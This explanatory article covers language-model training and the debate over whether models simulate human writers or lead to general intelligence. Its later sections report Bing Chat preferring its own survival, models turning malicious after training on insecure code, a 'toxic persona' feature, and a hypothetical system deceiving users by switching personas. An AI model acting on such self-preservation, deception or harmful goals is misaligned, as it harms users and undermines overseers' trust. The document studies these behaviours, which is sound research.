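# Language models as simulators of human text, and the case that they are a poor route to intelligence

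## How a language model learns from human text

A large language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) that takes in some text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train these models to predict an enormous body of mostly human writing. Some researchers regard the trained network as a simulator of the people and situations behind that writing. Critics answer that copying text yields an unreliable blend of what people happen to say. They argue that machine intelligence will have to come from learned models of the physical world, from trial and error, or from explicit symbols and programs. Much of the disagreement depends on what the training rewards.

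### Tokens and the corpus

A language model works with tokens, chunks of text that range from a single character to a whole common word. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these chunks. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring chunks in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. So "the" becomes one token early on, while a rare surname stays in several pieces. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi published unusually full records of its work in *K2-Horizon* (2026). It built its tokenizer this way from about 25 gigabytes of text, with a vocabulary of roughly 250,000 tokens for all but the smallest of its six models.

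Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token in a huge collection of text, called the corpus, from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, almost 14% from academic PDFs and about 7% from computer code on GitHub. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04%. Four of the K2-Horizon models trained on 22 trillion tokens. Their corpus includes web crawls, source code, old books from Project Gutenberg, court opinions, patents, biomedical papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

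Neither corpus is a fair sample of what people write. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion crawled documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, non-English pages and duplicates. It then repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highest, up to seven times. A good deal of the text in a recent corpus is also synthetic, meaning that another language model wrote it. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's training tokens are synthetic. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how a data company generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for a family of models, the largest of which trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

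Most of the synthetic text in the Arcee data rephrases web pages, so it is still based on human writing. The K2 maths solutions and programming exercises are further removed from human writing and carry the quirks of the model that produced them. When the K2 Team had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS write programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji, and the team had to remove the phrase. "Trained on human text" is still a reasonable shorthand in 2026, although models wrote some of the text.

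### What the loss rewards

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 2 bits when $p$ is 0.25, 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5, and zero when $p$ is 1, and it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The average penalty over the text is called the cross-entropy loss. After each batch of text, the program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

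For a sense of scale, a model that spread its probability evenly over 250,000 tokens would pay about 18 bits per token. The largest K2-Horizon model finished pretraining with a loss of 0.98. If that figure uses natural logarithms, as is the convention, it comes to about 1.4 bits, or a typical probability of 0.375 on exactly the right token. (Some of that text is synthetic and repetitive, which probably makes it easier to predict.)

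A language model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. Suppose, for illustration, that in some corpus "The capital of Australia is" is followed by "Canberra" 60% of the time and by "Sydney" 40% of the time. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4 has an average loss of 0.97 bits. A model that gives the correct answer, Canberra, 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has an average loss of 2.67 bits, because its loss is 6.6 bits each time "Sydney" appears. Training would push the second model towards the first.

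The result is general. Write $q(x)$ for the share of cases in which token $x$ comes next in the corpus and $p(x)$ for the probability the model gives it. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log_2 p(x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The term $H(q)$ is the entropy of the corpus, its built-in unpredictability, which no model can change. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between model and corpus. It is never negative and reaches zero only when $p$ and $q$ are identical. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) defines such a rule as one whose expected score is best only when the model reports the true probabilities. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) identifies the standard training loss as one of these rules, the logarithmic score.

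"True" here means true to the data. The loss rewards a model for predicting what was likely to come next in the corpus, whether or not it is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes pretraining as an attempt to match the distribution of a body of text which "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". The K2 Team did not check most of its synthetic maths solutions, reasoning that an error such as "2+2=5" is one mislabelled token among thousands of sound ones. That seems right for scattered errors, which tend to average out. It is less reassuring about popular mistakes, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital, because they all push the model towards the same wrong answer.

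A language model predicts each token from the whole preceding text, which may run to thousands of tokens. After three pages of a geography textbook, "Canberra" is almost certain to follow "The capital of Australia is", but it is less likely in a forum thread full of spelling mistakes. A model can therefore lower its loss by inferring what kind of document the text comes from and what kind of person would have written it. The view that language models simulate writers starts from this observation.

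A real model never reaches the optimum. Almost every passage longer than a few dozen words is unique, so the model can't rely on a table of frequencies and has to generalise from similar passages. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the distribution of human text perfectly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

### Sampling and temperature

A trained model outputs probabilities for the next token. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong.

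Temperature is a setting that adjusts how the program draws the next token. The program raises every probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At $T = 1$, the probabilities don't change. At $T = 0.5$, the 60–40 split between Canberra and Sydney becomes 69–31, and at $T = 2$ it becomes 55–45. As $T$ approaches zero, the program picks the most probable token every time. A low temperature often makes a model more accurate, since the most common answer is often right. But if 60% of the corpus had said Sydney, the model would answer Sydney every time at a temperature near zero.

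### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If it is given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions, as an exam paper would. The later stages that make it reliably answer questions are called post-training.

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example dialogues where an assistant responds well. The loss is typically the same cross-entropy as before, so the model is still learning to imitate text, but from a much narrower source. Preference tuning comes next. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce answers that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation is a simpler variant that trains the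 language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a second network.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the stage that has changed most in recent years. The model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem or repairing code, and a program checks the outcome. Training then raises the probability of the token sequences that led to a pass. Ettinger and colleagues trained their Olmo 3 Think model with supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation and then this kind of reinforcement learning, and report gains at each step. They also ran the reinforcement learning directly on the base model, with no example dialogues in between, to study how the pretraining data affects the result.

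Pretraining treats every token in the corpus as correct because it is there. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses similar machinery, but the model generates the text itself, and that text counts only as far as a checker passes the result. This training can therefore reinforce a solution that no one has written down, or even a method that no one would have thought of, provided that the model happens to produce it. That condition matters because the base model determines what the early attempts look like, and researchers still dispute how far the measured gains go beyond what the base model could already do.

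A 2026 assistant, then, has been trained to do more than imitate text. A member of the Olmo team wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* (2025), a newsletter post on the release, that the entire industry rebuilt its training in 2025 to focus on reasoning. The same post calls reports of pretraining's demise overstated, and Olmo's training supports this, since building the base model took over 90% of the computation.

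Copying can also come after trial and error. For its largest model, the K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, in search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following, with a verifier to score each attempt. It then merged their weights into one model and finished with another round of supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, many of which came from other companies' models. Post-training took 13.3 days, with 4.7 spent on reinforcement learning and 8.6 on fine-tuning.

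The team had also mixed recordings of software agents at work into the last part of next-token training. In every recording, the code sat in a folder called "/workspace". The trained model imitated this accidental detail and kept looking for the folder on machines that did not have it, where its pass rate fell by 40%. The team fixed the problem by adding more data with varied folders.

### Three claims that often run together

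People arguing about language models often conflate three claims: that pretraining is imitation, that the finished system only imitates, and that the approach cannot reach general intelligence. Knowing whether one of these claims is true does not settle whether the next one is.

Pretraining is imitation in the sense that the loss trains the model to fit the distribution of a corpus, and hardly anyone disputes this. People disagree about whether it is merely imitation. Kalai and colleagues, who are critical of what pretraining produces, still reject the label of autocomplete. They point out that any distribution over whole documents can be broken down into one-word-at-a-time predictions, and that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Defenders of the approach add that very good imitation may require the model to work out what the writer knew.

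The claim that the finished system only imitates fairly described a base model in 2020. It is wrong about how developers train current assistants, since the Olmo and K2 records both include a stage that rewards results. Reinforcement learning may still mostly bring out abilities that the model had already learned by imitation, but testing this weaker claim requires empirical evidence beyond the training recipe.

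The seriously disputed claim is that this approach cannot reach general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that intelligence needs a learned model of the physical world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds that it needs learning from experience, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that it needs explicit symbols. The companies that build the largest models are investing heavily in the expectation that the approach can succeed.

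*Process vs. Product*, an essay from the GPT-4 period, goes from a point about pretraining to a verdict on the whole approach. It calls language models "a side track" on the way to general intelligence because they learn from finished books and code, never from the drafting and debugging. It adds that the loss gives every word equal weight, so "The capital of France is Rome" is penalized no more than a harmless change of wording. This second point is overstated. Each token does get equal weight in the average, but its penalty depends on the probability the model gave it, and a model that gave "Paris" only 1% would incur a loss of 6.6 bits on that token. Still, most tokens in most texts concern wording, so most of the training signal does too.

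The complaint about finished products is stronger, and GPT-4 failed in all ten attempts to multiply 3523 by 5573. As a remedy, the essay proposes training models on the process of working through a task, either by recording people at work or by letting the model try repeatedly and rewarding success. But developers have since done both with language models as the starting point. The essay doubted that models could learn to talk themselves step by step through a long problem, and acknowledged that its forecast might fail if they did.

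## The view that a language model simulates the writers of its text

In the essay *Simulators*, published in September 2022, a researcher writing under the name janus proposed thinking of a base model as a simulator. Two years earlier, OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown that a network trained only to predict text could hold a conversation or write a passable story. Janus describes the network as a rule for continuing text, with no character of its own. The people who seem to speak in the text are products of that rule.

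### A mixture of writers

The best prediction of the next token depends on who is writing. Picture the corpus as the work of many kinds of writer. Given the text so far, $c$, the probability that token $x$ comes next is

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_w p(w\mid c)\,p(x\mid w,c).$$

The formula multiplies the probability that the text so far, $c$, came from a writer of kind $w$ by the probability that such a writer would continue with $x$, then adds up these products over all kinds of writer. The first probability changes as the text goes on, because every word is evidence about the writer. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to $p(w)\,p(c\mid w)$, which is how common such writers are times how likely they were to write $c$.

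Take an invented corpus in which careful writers produce 70% of the passages about Australia's capital and name it correctly with probability 0.98. Careless writers produce the other 30% and get it right with probability 0.2. With nothing else to go on, a well-trained model says Canberra with probability

$$0.7\times 0.98+0.3\times 0.2=0.746.$$

No writer in this corpus is right 74.6% of the time. The figure blends the accuracy of different writers, and critics of language models consider such blends unreliable.

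Now suppose the prompt contains a slip, say "it's" where "its" belongs, that careful writers make 2% of the time and careless ones 40%. The weight on the careful writers falls from 0.7 to

$$\frac{0.7\times 0.02}{0.7\times 0.02+0.3\times 0.4}\approx 0.10,$$

and the probability of Canberra falls to about 0.28. The misplaced apostrophe has nothing to do with Australia. It matters only because it is evidence about the writer.

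Each token the model samples joins the context and becomes further evidence about who is writing. If the model gives the right city a probability of 0.746 but samples the wrong one, the weight on the careless writers rises from 0.3 to about 0.94, and the rest of the passage will probably be careless too.

The argument so far applies probability theory to a corpus with several kinds of writer, and it doesn't show whether a trained network keeps anything like a record of the writer inside it. Andreas (2022) tested this in *Language Models as Agent Models*, using an artificial encyclopedia in which each article was a list of ten statements by one writer. A third of the writers believed one set of statements, A, and a third believed a different set, B. The rest believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, without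 labels showing who wrote each one.

When Andreas sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything, which is close to the thirds he started with. A simple linear classifier could also identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on articles it had not seen. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network produced A statements 89% of the time. So the network had learned to represent the type of author, and this representation controlled what it wrote, although the encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent.

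Andreas makes the same two claims about real language models, but more cautiously. He says the models sometimes infer a rough, partial representation of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this representation then shapes the text they produce. One of his examples is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and it matched the review's score, simplified to good or bad, 92% of the time. Forcing the unit's value up or down made the generated reviews favourable or hostile.

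Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a thoughtful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt was full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained relevant facts, so the model could evidently give truthful answers that the ordinary prompt failed to bring out. Still, 42% of the answers attributed to Professor Smith were wrong, and Andreas stresses that the experiments he surveys cover narrow aspects of belief and intention.

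### Why the older categories fit badly

janus approached the subject from a different direction, by asking what type of AI a base model is. People who wrote about the risks of advanced AI before GPT-3 had a ready set of types, chiefly the agent, the oracle and the tool. janus argues that a base model can behave like any of them and is none of them.

An agent acts to achieve a goal. Reinforcement learning tends to produce networks that are themselves agents, such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which plays Go to win. A base model given a story about a smuggler will work out his bribes and visas, and it will just as readily write the customs officer who catches him. Both characters have goals, but the network does nothing to keep either of them going when the scene ends.

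janus argues against treating the model as an agent whose only goal is to predict well or to play its roles well. Such an agent, janus says, should want text that is easier to predict and should try to steer conversations towards it. It should also want to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Pretraining doesn't push a model towards any of this, because the model never acts on its predictions during that stage and so is never scored on what its output leads to. janus considers an agent behind the roles an extra hypothesis without evidence, like supposing that physics is someone who cares about moving the planets correctly.

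An oracle is a system built to give true answers. A base model is trained for realism, which includes being wrong wherever the likely writer would be wrong. A prompt can make it answer like an oracle, for instance by opening with a list of correctly answered questions. janus concludes that a bad test result shows that one prompt failed, and that another may do much better. The Professor Smith experiment supports this.

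A tool is a system made for one job, like Google Maps. People use base models for many jobs, but pretraining didn't optimise them for any of these.

The nearest existing term is behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning in which a system learns a skill from recordings of someone who has it. janus accepts that the term is literally correct but thinks it wrongly suggests that the system copies a single demonstrator and can only reproduce what that demonstrator did. Most of the prompts that a model continues sensibly do not appear in its training data. People can combine familiar words to describe situations that nobody has described before, and a model that has learned how these combinations work can continue those descriptions.

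### The rule and what it produces

janus therefore separates the simulator, which is the trained model seen as a rule for continuing text, from its simulacra, the characters and processes that appear when the rule runs. The comparison is with the laws of physics. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course material, although the same laws moved the student's pen. Another student, under the same laws, passes. In the same way, a wrong answer from a base model belongs to the simulacrum that the prompt set up.

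The distinction between a simulator and its simulacra splits the question "Is GPT-3 an agent?" into whether the simulator is an agent and whether its simulacra are. Some simulacra are agents, while others, such as weather reports or tables of dates, are not. If janus is right, the simulator isn't an agent.

The physics comparison has weak points, several of which janus acknowledges. The laws of physics act on the full state of the world, whereas a page of text leaves out almost everything that led its author to the next word. Many different rules could also fit the same corpus equally well but give different predictions for prompts unlike anything in it. The most serious difference is where knowledge is stored. A student's knowledge of chemistry is in the student and not in the laws of physics, whereas a language model's is in its weights, which are part of the "law". Simulacra of the same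 model therefore draw on the same facts, and the simulator is much less neutral than a physical law.

The essay's boldest claim is what janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis. The older orthogonality thesis holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. janus adds that agents are in principle predictable, and concludes that a system trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals at all, at any level of skill up to its own limit. A better predictor doesn't lose the ability to predict fools. (How high that limit goes, and whether good prediction requires more than human ability, is a separate argument.)

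The thesis seems right as a claim about what the training objective permits, because the loss rewards accurate prediction whether the smuggler or the customs officer wins. It is less informative about any particular model. Human text contains a lot of evidence about people who want money or revenge, but a network trained on it has to extrapolate when a prompt describes a goal that nobody has written about. The thesis also isn't reassuring about safety, since a simulator with no goals of its own can still simulate a character with terrible goals.

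### Role play

By the spring of 2023, millions of people were talking to chatbots, some of which behaved strangely. Microsoft's Bing Chat told one user that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) wanted to describe such behaviour without attributing human feelings to a network.

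Their answer starts from how a simple chatbot works. Hidden text at the start of the conversation describes a helpful assistant and gives a few lines of sample dialogue. The model continues this script, in effect playing the role it describes. As the conversation grows, the user's words become part of the script too, so a user can draw the model into a different role, knowingly or not. Novels and films are full of rejected lovers and computers that kill to protect themselves, so the model can play either role. When Bing Chat talked about its survival, it was continuing a dialogue as a threatened character would.

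Shanahan and colleagues think a language model is less like an actor with a fixed part than an improviser who has not yet decided which character to play. They borrow janus's picture of many simulacra in superposition, each consistent with the dialogue so far, and illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. When a chatbot says "I've thought of an object", it need not have picked one, as a person would have, and only has to give answers that fit its earlier answers. If the player gives up and asks for the object, the chatbot names one that fits. If the player then regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits.

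A footnote in the paper points out that the system can easily avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden monologue. Assistants that reason privately before they answer are now common, and one that wrote "a teapot" in its private notes, and kept the notes, would be committed to that object. The superposition therefore depends on what the context leaves open and is not a permanent property of the technology.

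Shanahan and colleagues also use regeneration to separate different kinds of false statement. If a model is making something up, its answers will vary from one attempt to the next, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. If the model plays an honest character but has wrong or outdated information in its weights, its answers will agree. A model whose training data ends before December 2022 may consistently name France as football's world champions. A deceptive character may also be consistent, but will tell different people different lies. In their example, a dishonest car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. An investigator could detect this by posing as each buyer and comparing the answers.

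These writers share the basic view but differ in how much they claim for it. Andreas writes about human authors with beliefs and purposes, and claims that a network represents some of those beliefs. Shanahan and colleagues offer only a vocabulary and take no position on what is inside the network. janus goes further, claiming that a simulator can simulate not just a speaker but also a storm or a trial, and takes seriously the idea that a good enough simulator could be the foundation of general intelligence. Andreas expects that robust agents will need new mechanisms for long-term memory and planning, with text-trained models as a starting point. The writers also use the word "simulator" slightly differently. Shanahan and colleagues apply it to the model together with the sampling program and the user interface, while janus usually means the trained model.

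### The assistant as a character

All of this concerns base models, as Shanahan and colleagues say explicitly. They warn that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down after reinforcement learning. Yet nearly everyone who uses a language model today uses a post-trained one.

The fullest attempt to extend the view is *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They argue that the view still holds after post-training. In their account, a network learns to simulate a huge number of characters, or personas, during pretraining, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They credit the idea to earlier work, including that of janus, Andreas and Shanahan.

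Their theory has the same form as the Canberra example, with training dialogues as the evidence instead of the misplaced apostrophe. Formally, pretraining supplies a prior distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. When training rewards a reply $y$ to a user's message $x$, personas that would have answered $x$ with $y$ gain weight and the others lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. One can then predict what the system will do by asking what the Assistant would do.

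The best evidence for this view comes from models trained on odd data. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and its answers began to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. In another experiment, they trained a model to use archaic names for birds. When asked about other subjects, it sometimes answered as if it were in the nineteenth century, for example by stating that the United States had 38 states. The bird names have no obvious technical link to the number of states, but a person who uses those names is quite likely to be writing in the nineteenth century.

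The theory also explains why a small change to the prompt can prevent the effect. If the user in the training dialogues explicitly asks for insecure code, the model doesn't become broadly malicious, even though it trains on essentially the same code. A helpful person might write insecure code on request, so the code is no longer evidence that its writer is malicious.

A critic in the online discussion of the essay objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. The critic argued that most insecure code comes from well-meaning people who don't know better, so if the model had stayed friendly, the theory's defenders would have said it had learned to play an incompetent programmer. One author replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary incompetence, and that around a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user of a machine full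 access to a file. He added that the model should be compared with itself before this training. The critic still thought the code looked ordinary, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

The reply about the comparison seems correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of programmers are malicious and that they plant unexplained security holes ten times as often as the rest. A programmer who plants one such hole then has about a 9% chance of being malicious, which is still low but about nine times higher than before. The trained models fit this pattern, since their broadly malicious answers are still rare but more common than before.

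But the same arithmetic counts against a literal reading of the theory. A strict Bayesian who saw this evidence repeated in dialogue after dialogue would soon be almost certain of malice, and the models don't behave as if they were anywhere near that certain. Either the updating is much looser than Bayes' rule, or the persona that best fits the data is only occasionally malicious. The theory therefore still hasn't met the critic's request for surprising predictions made in advance.

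Tice and colleagues came closer to such a test by changing the pretraining data. The finished assistant behaved worse when they increased the share of text describing AI systems that behave badly, and better when they increased the share describing AI systems that behave well. Both results would be expected if the Assistant draws on the AI characters in the corpus.

Researchers have also looked for personas inside the networks by studying activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. Wang and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had turned malicious after narrow training, and found a pattern of activations that they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the model's behaviour worse, and suppressing it made the behaviour better. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining documents,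 so the bad behaviour seems to have reused something the network already had.

*The Assistant Axis*, by Lu and colleagues, applies this approach to the assistant. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, Lu's team found a direction in activation space that tracks how assistant-like the model's current character is. The trained Assistant is at one extreme of this axis, near helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the other extreme, the models responded as if they had forgotten that they were AI assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved a model in that direction without intervention, and its behaviour became less assistant-like.

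Lu and colleagues found the same axis in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. This supports the theory, because if post-training had built the Assistant from nothing, its main axis should have been new. Marks and colleagues caution that features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, in which case the published findings would make reuse look more common than it is.

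Assistants behave like people at unexpected moments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when explaining why humans crave sugar. Another Claude model, which was running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic's announcement of the *persona selection model* says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that lacked it.

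Language models also make mistakes that no person would. When asked whether "3 + 5 = 8" is correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded privately that it was, answered that it was not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a faulty performance, like that of an actor who can't make a character believable because the stage directions contradict each other. They may well be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the theory and alien behaviour counts as a failed attempt at a human-like character, little behaviour could count against it. The experiments that intervene on training data or activations are stronger evidence than any collection of quotations.

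### Whether reinforcement learning builds an agent

janus's case against calling a base model an agent rested on a fact about pretraining: the model never acts, so nothing rewards it for the results of its actions. Reinforcement learning supplies exactly that reward. On this objection, a system that has been through enough of that training stops being a character in a text and becomes an agent in the ordinary sense, with goals that come from the rewards.

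Such training can create agents without any characters from a corpus to draw on. Marks and colleagues themselves point to the programs that started from random weights and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without any human games to copy.

They have also found evidence that post-training produces something more than a predictor. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user is about to flip a coin. If it comes up heads, the assistant will calculate a probability with dice, a task the model tends to prefer. If it comes up tails, the assistant will write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The text stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words. It continued with heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, which paired five preferred tasks with five disliked ones and swapped heads and tails, Claude consistently favoured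 the outcome that led to the preferred task. Claude's base model typically gave each side about 50%.

A neutral simulator should treat a coin as fair, so this result counts against the idea that a trained assistant is still purely a predictor of text. It doesn't show whether the network as a whole acquired the preference, the Assistant's traits leak into every other voice the network produces, or the model learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Outside a chat, the same models still resemble base models in most other respects. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a programming notebook and continued the file.

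The system could also develop a goal that none of its personas has, through the way it switches between them. For example, if a company rewards its assistant for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to detect when a user is getting bored and switch to a livelier character.

Marks and colleagues give a similar example for honesty. A network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who lies, or, whenever the Olympics come up, it might switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth. The system as a whole deceives its users in both cases, but someone looking for dishonest characters would find one only in the first.

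Marks and colleagues answer the objection with two reasons to expect that personas still explain most of a model's behavior. First, post-training may mainly bring out what the model already learned in pretraining. The evidence they cite for this is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities. Second, a base model already contains flexible mechanisms for simulating people who pursue goals, and training tends to adapt existing mechanisms before it builds new ones, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

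The argument from economy seems the stronger of the two, at least for assistants that work through conversation, where a helpful person is a good model of what the training rewards. It should weaken as tasks become less like anything a person does, and Marks and colleagues mention direct control of hundreds of factories as a possible case. They also expect the first argument to weaken as post-training grows, although pretraining can still take up most of the computation, as it did for Olmo 3. They say that their theory did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when reinforcement learning expanded sharply, but they present this as an impression from working with these models every day, not as a measurement.

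In the comments on the essay, one reader expected heavy training on agent tasks to distort the Assistant gradually. "Honest" might come to mean whatever does not interfere with the task, and habits such as gathering resources, useful at first for helping people, might become goals in their own right. One of the authors asked whether the result would descend from the Assistant as a flipper descends from a leg, while no longer resembling any character in the corpus. The reader agreed. If so, asking what a helpful person would do will predict the system's behavior less and less well, even though no separate agent ever replaced the Assistant.

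## The view that predicting text can lead to general intelligence

On janus's account, a base model can play characters at any level of skill up to its own limit, which leaves open how high that limit is. Many people who build language models think it is very high. They argue that predicting text, either by itself or as the first stage of a longer training process, leads towards general intelligence, roughly the ability to do any intellectual work a person can do.

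### Text as a trace of the world

The best-known version comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist. The day after OpenAI released GPT-4, he spoke with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he calls text "a projection of the world" and says that a network which compresses it very well learns some representation of the process that produced it. His example is a detective novel that ends with the detective announcing the culprit's name. The model can use grammar to predict that a name comes next and the cast list to narrow the choice to a few suspects, but to predict the name more reliably, it has to work out who did it.

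The argument has three premises. The first is that events in the world affect what people write, so text carries information about those events. For example, a harbour's tide table depends on the moon and the shape of the coast. The second is that a model which captures these causes will predict text better than one which has memorised its surface. A model that has learned how tides are calculated can predict next year's table, which it couldn't do by memorising old ones. The third is that training keeps lowering the loss for as long as the model's predictions can be improved. If all three hold, a model that keeps improving must eventually capture everything about the world that affects what people write.

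For janus, the ceiling is whatever all the texts in the corpus together imply about the world, which would be more than any one writer knows. The corpus includes log files, case reports and experimental results by people who never read each other's work. Sutskever drew a similar conclusion in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023). When Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance, Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough network what a person of great insight and wisdom would do, even if no such person exists. Patel asked where the network would get that insight, and Sutskever said from data about ordinary people.

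### Prediction as compression

Sutskever talks about compression because predicting a text and compressing it are, in a precise sense, the same task. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same language model, and the sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible. They can use arithmetic coding. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the slice for the token that actually comes next, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and continues to the end of the text. The sender then transmits only a binary fraction that falls in the final slice. The receiver recovers the text by running the model and checking which slice contains the fraction at each step.

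For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Canberra a probability of 0.6 and Sydney 0.4. If the next word is Sydney, the sender keeps the slice from 0.6 to 1. If a full stop comes next, and the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and assigned it the lower half of that slice, the sender keeps 0.6 to 0.8. The three bits 101 identify this slice, because every binary fraction that begins 0.101 lies between 0.625 and 0.75.

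The width of the final slice is the product of all the probabilities, and the message needs about as many bits as the negative logarithm of that width:

$$-\log_2(p_1p_2\cdots p_n)=-\log_2 p_1-\log_2 p_2-\cdots-\log_2 p_n.$$

The right-hand side is the model's total loss on the text. In the example it is 2.3 bits, which rounds up to three. Rounding adds at most two bits to a message of any length, so a model with a lower loss compresses text better. The largest K2-Horizon model has a loss of 1.4 bits per token, which compresses a text to less than a tenth of the space it would need if every token had a code of the same length.

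Good compression depends on finding regularities. The method of column addition takes up far less space than a list of all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers, and a network has little room for lists. Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), calculated that a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store about 0.07 bits per training token. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls what the weights retain "a hazy recollection" of the documents. This limit makes a general rule more useful than stored examples, but the rule doesn't have to be the true one. In a detective novel, for example, guessing that the culprit is the least likely character also improves compression, without any reasoning from the clues.

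The argument is weakest where it moves from perfect prediction to real networks. A real network has a fixed size, does a fixed amount of computation per token and trains on a finite corpus, so it may fall far short of perfect prediction and still rely on shortcuts. It may also be unable to learn some things because nobody has written them down, such as a carpenter's feel for wood.

Sutskever offered a reason to expect large networks to get close. In a Stanford talk, *Inside OpenAI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), he assumed that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones. If so, a large network that guesses the next word really well may not be very different from a person speaking. He has also made a related inference, that a ten-layer network should manage any mental task that a brain completes in a tenth of a second. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*,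 a critical forum post, calls this inference "extraordinarily dubious". The critic has a point, because training may never find the weights that would let a network do a task, even if such weights exist. By the time of that interview, Sutskever thought that language models generalise much worse than people. The argument from the limit is sound within its scope, but only experiments on trained networks can show how much they have learned about the world.

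### Predicting a writer and being one

A common objection is that a model trained on human text can be no smarter than the smartest person who wrote some of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, answered this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023).

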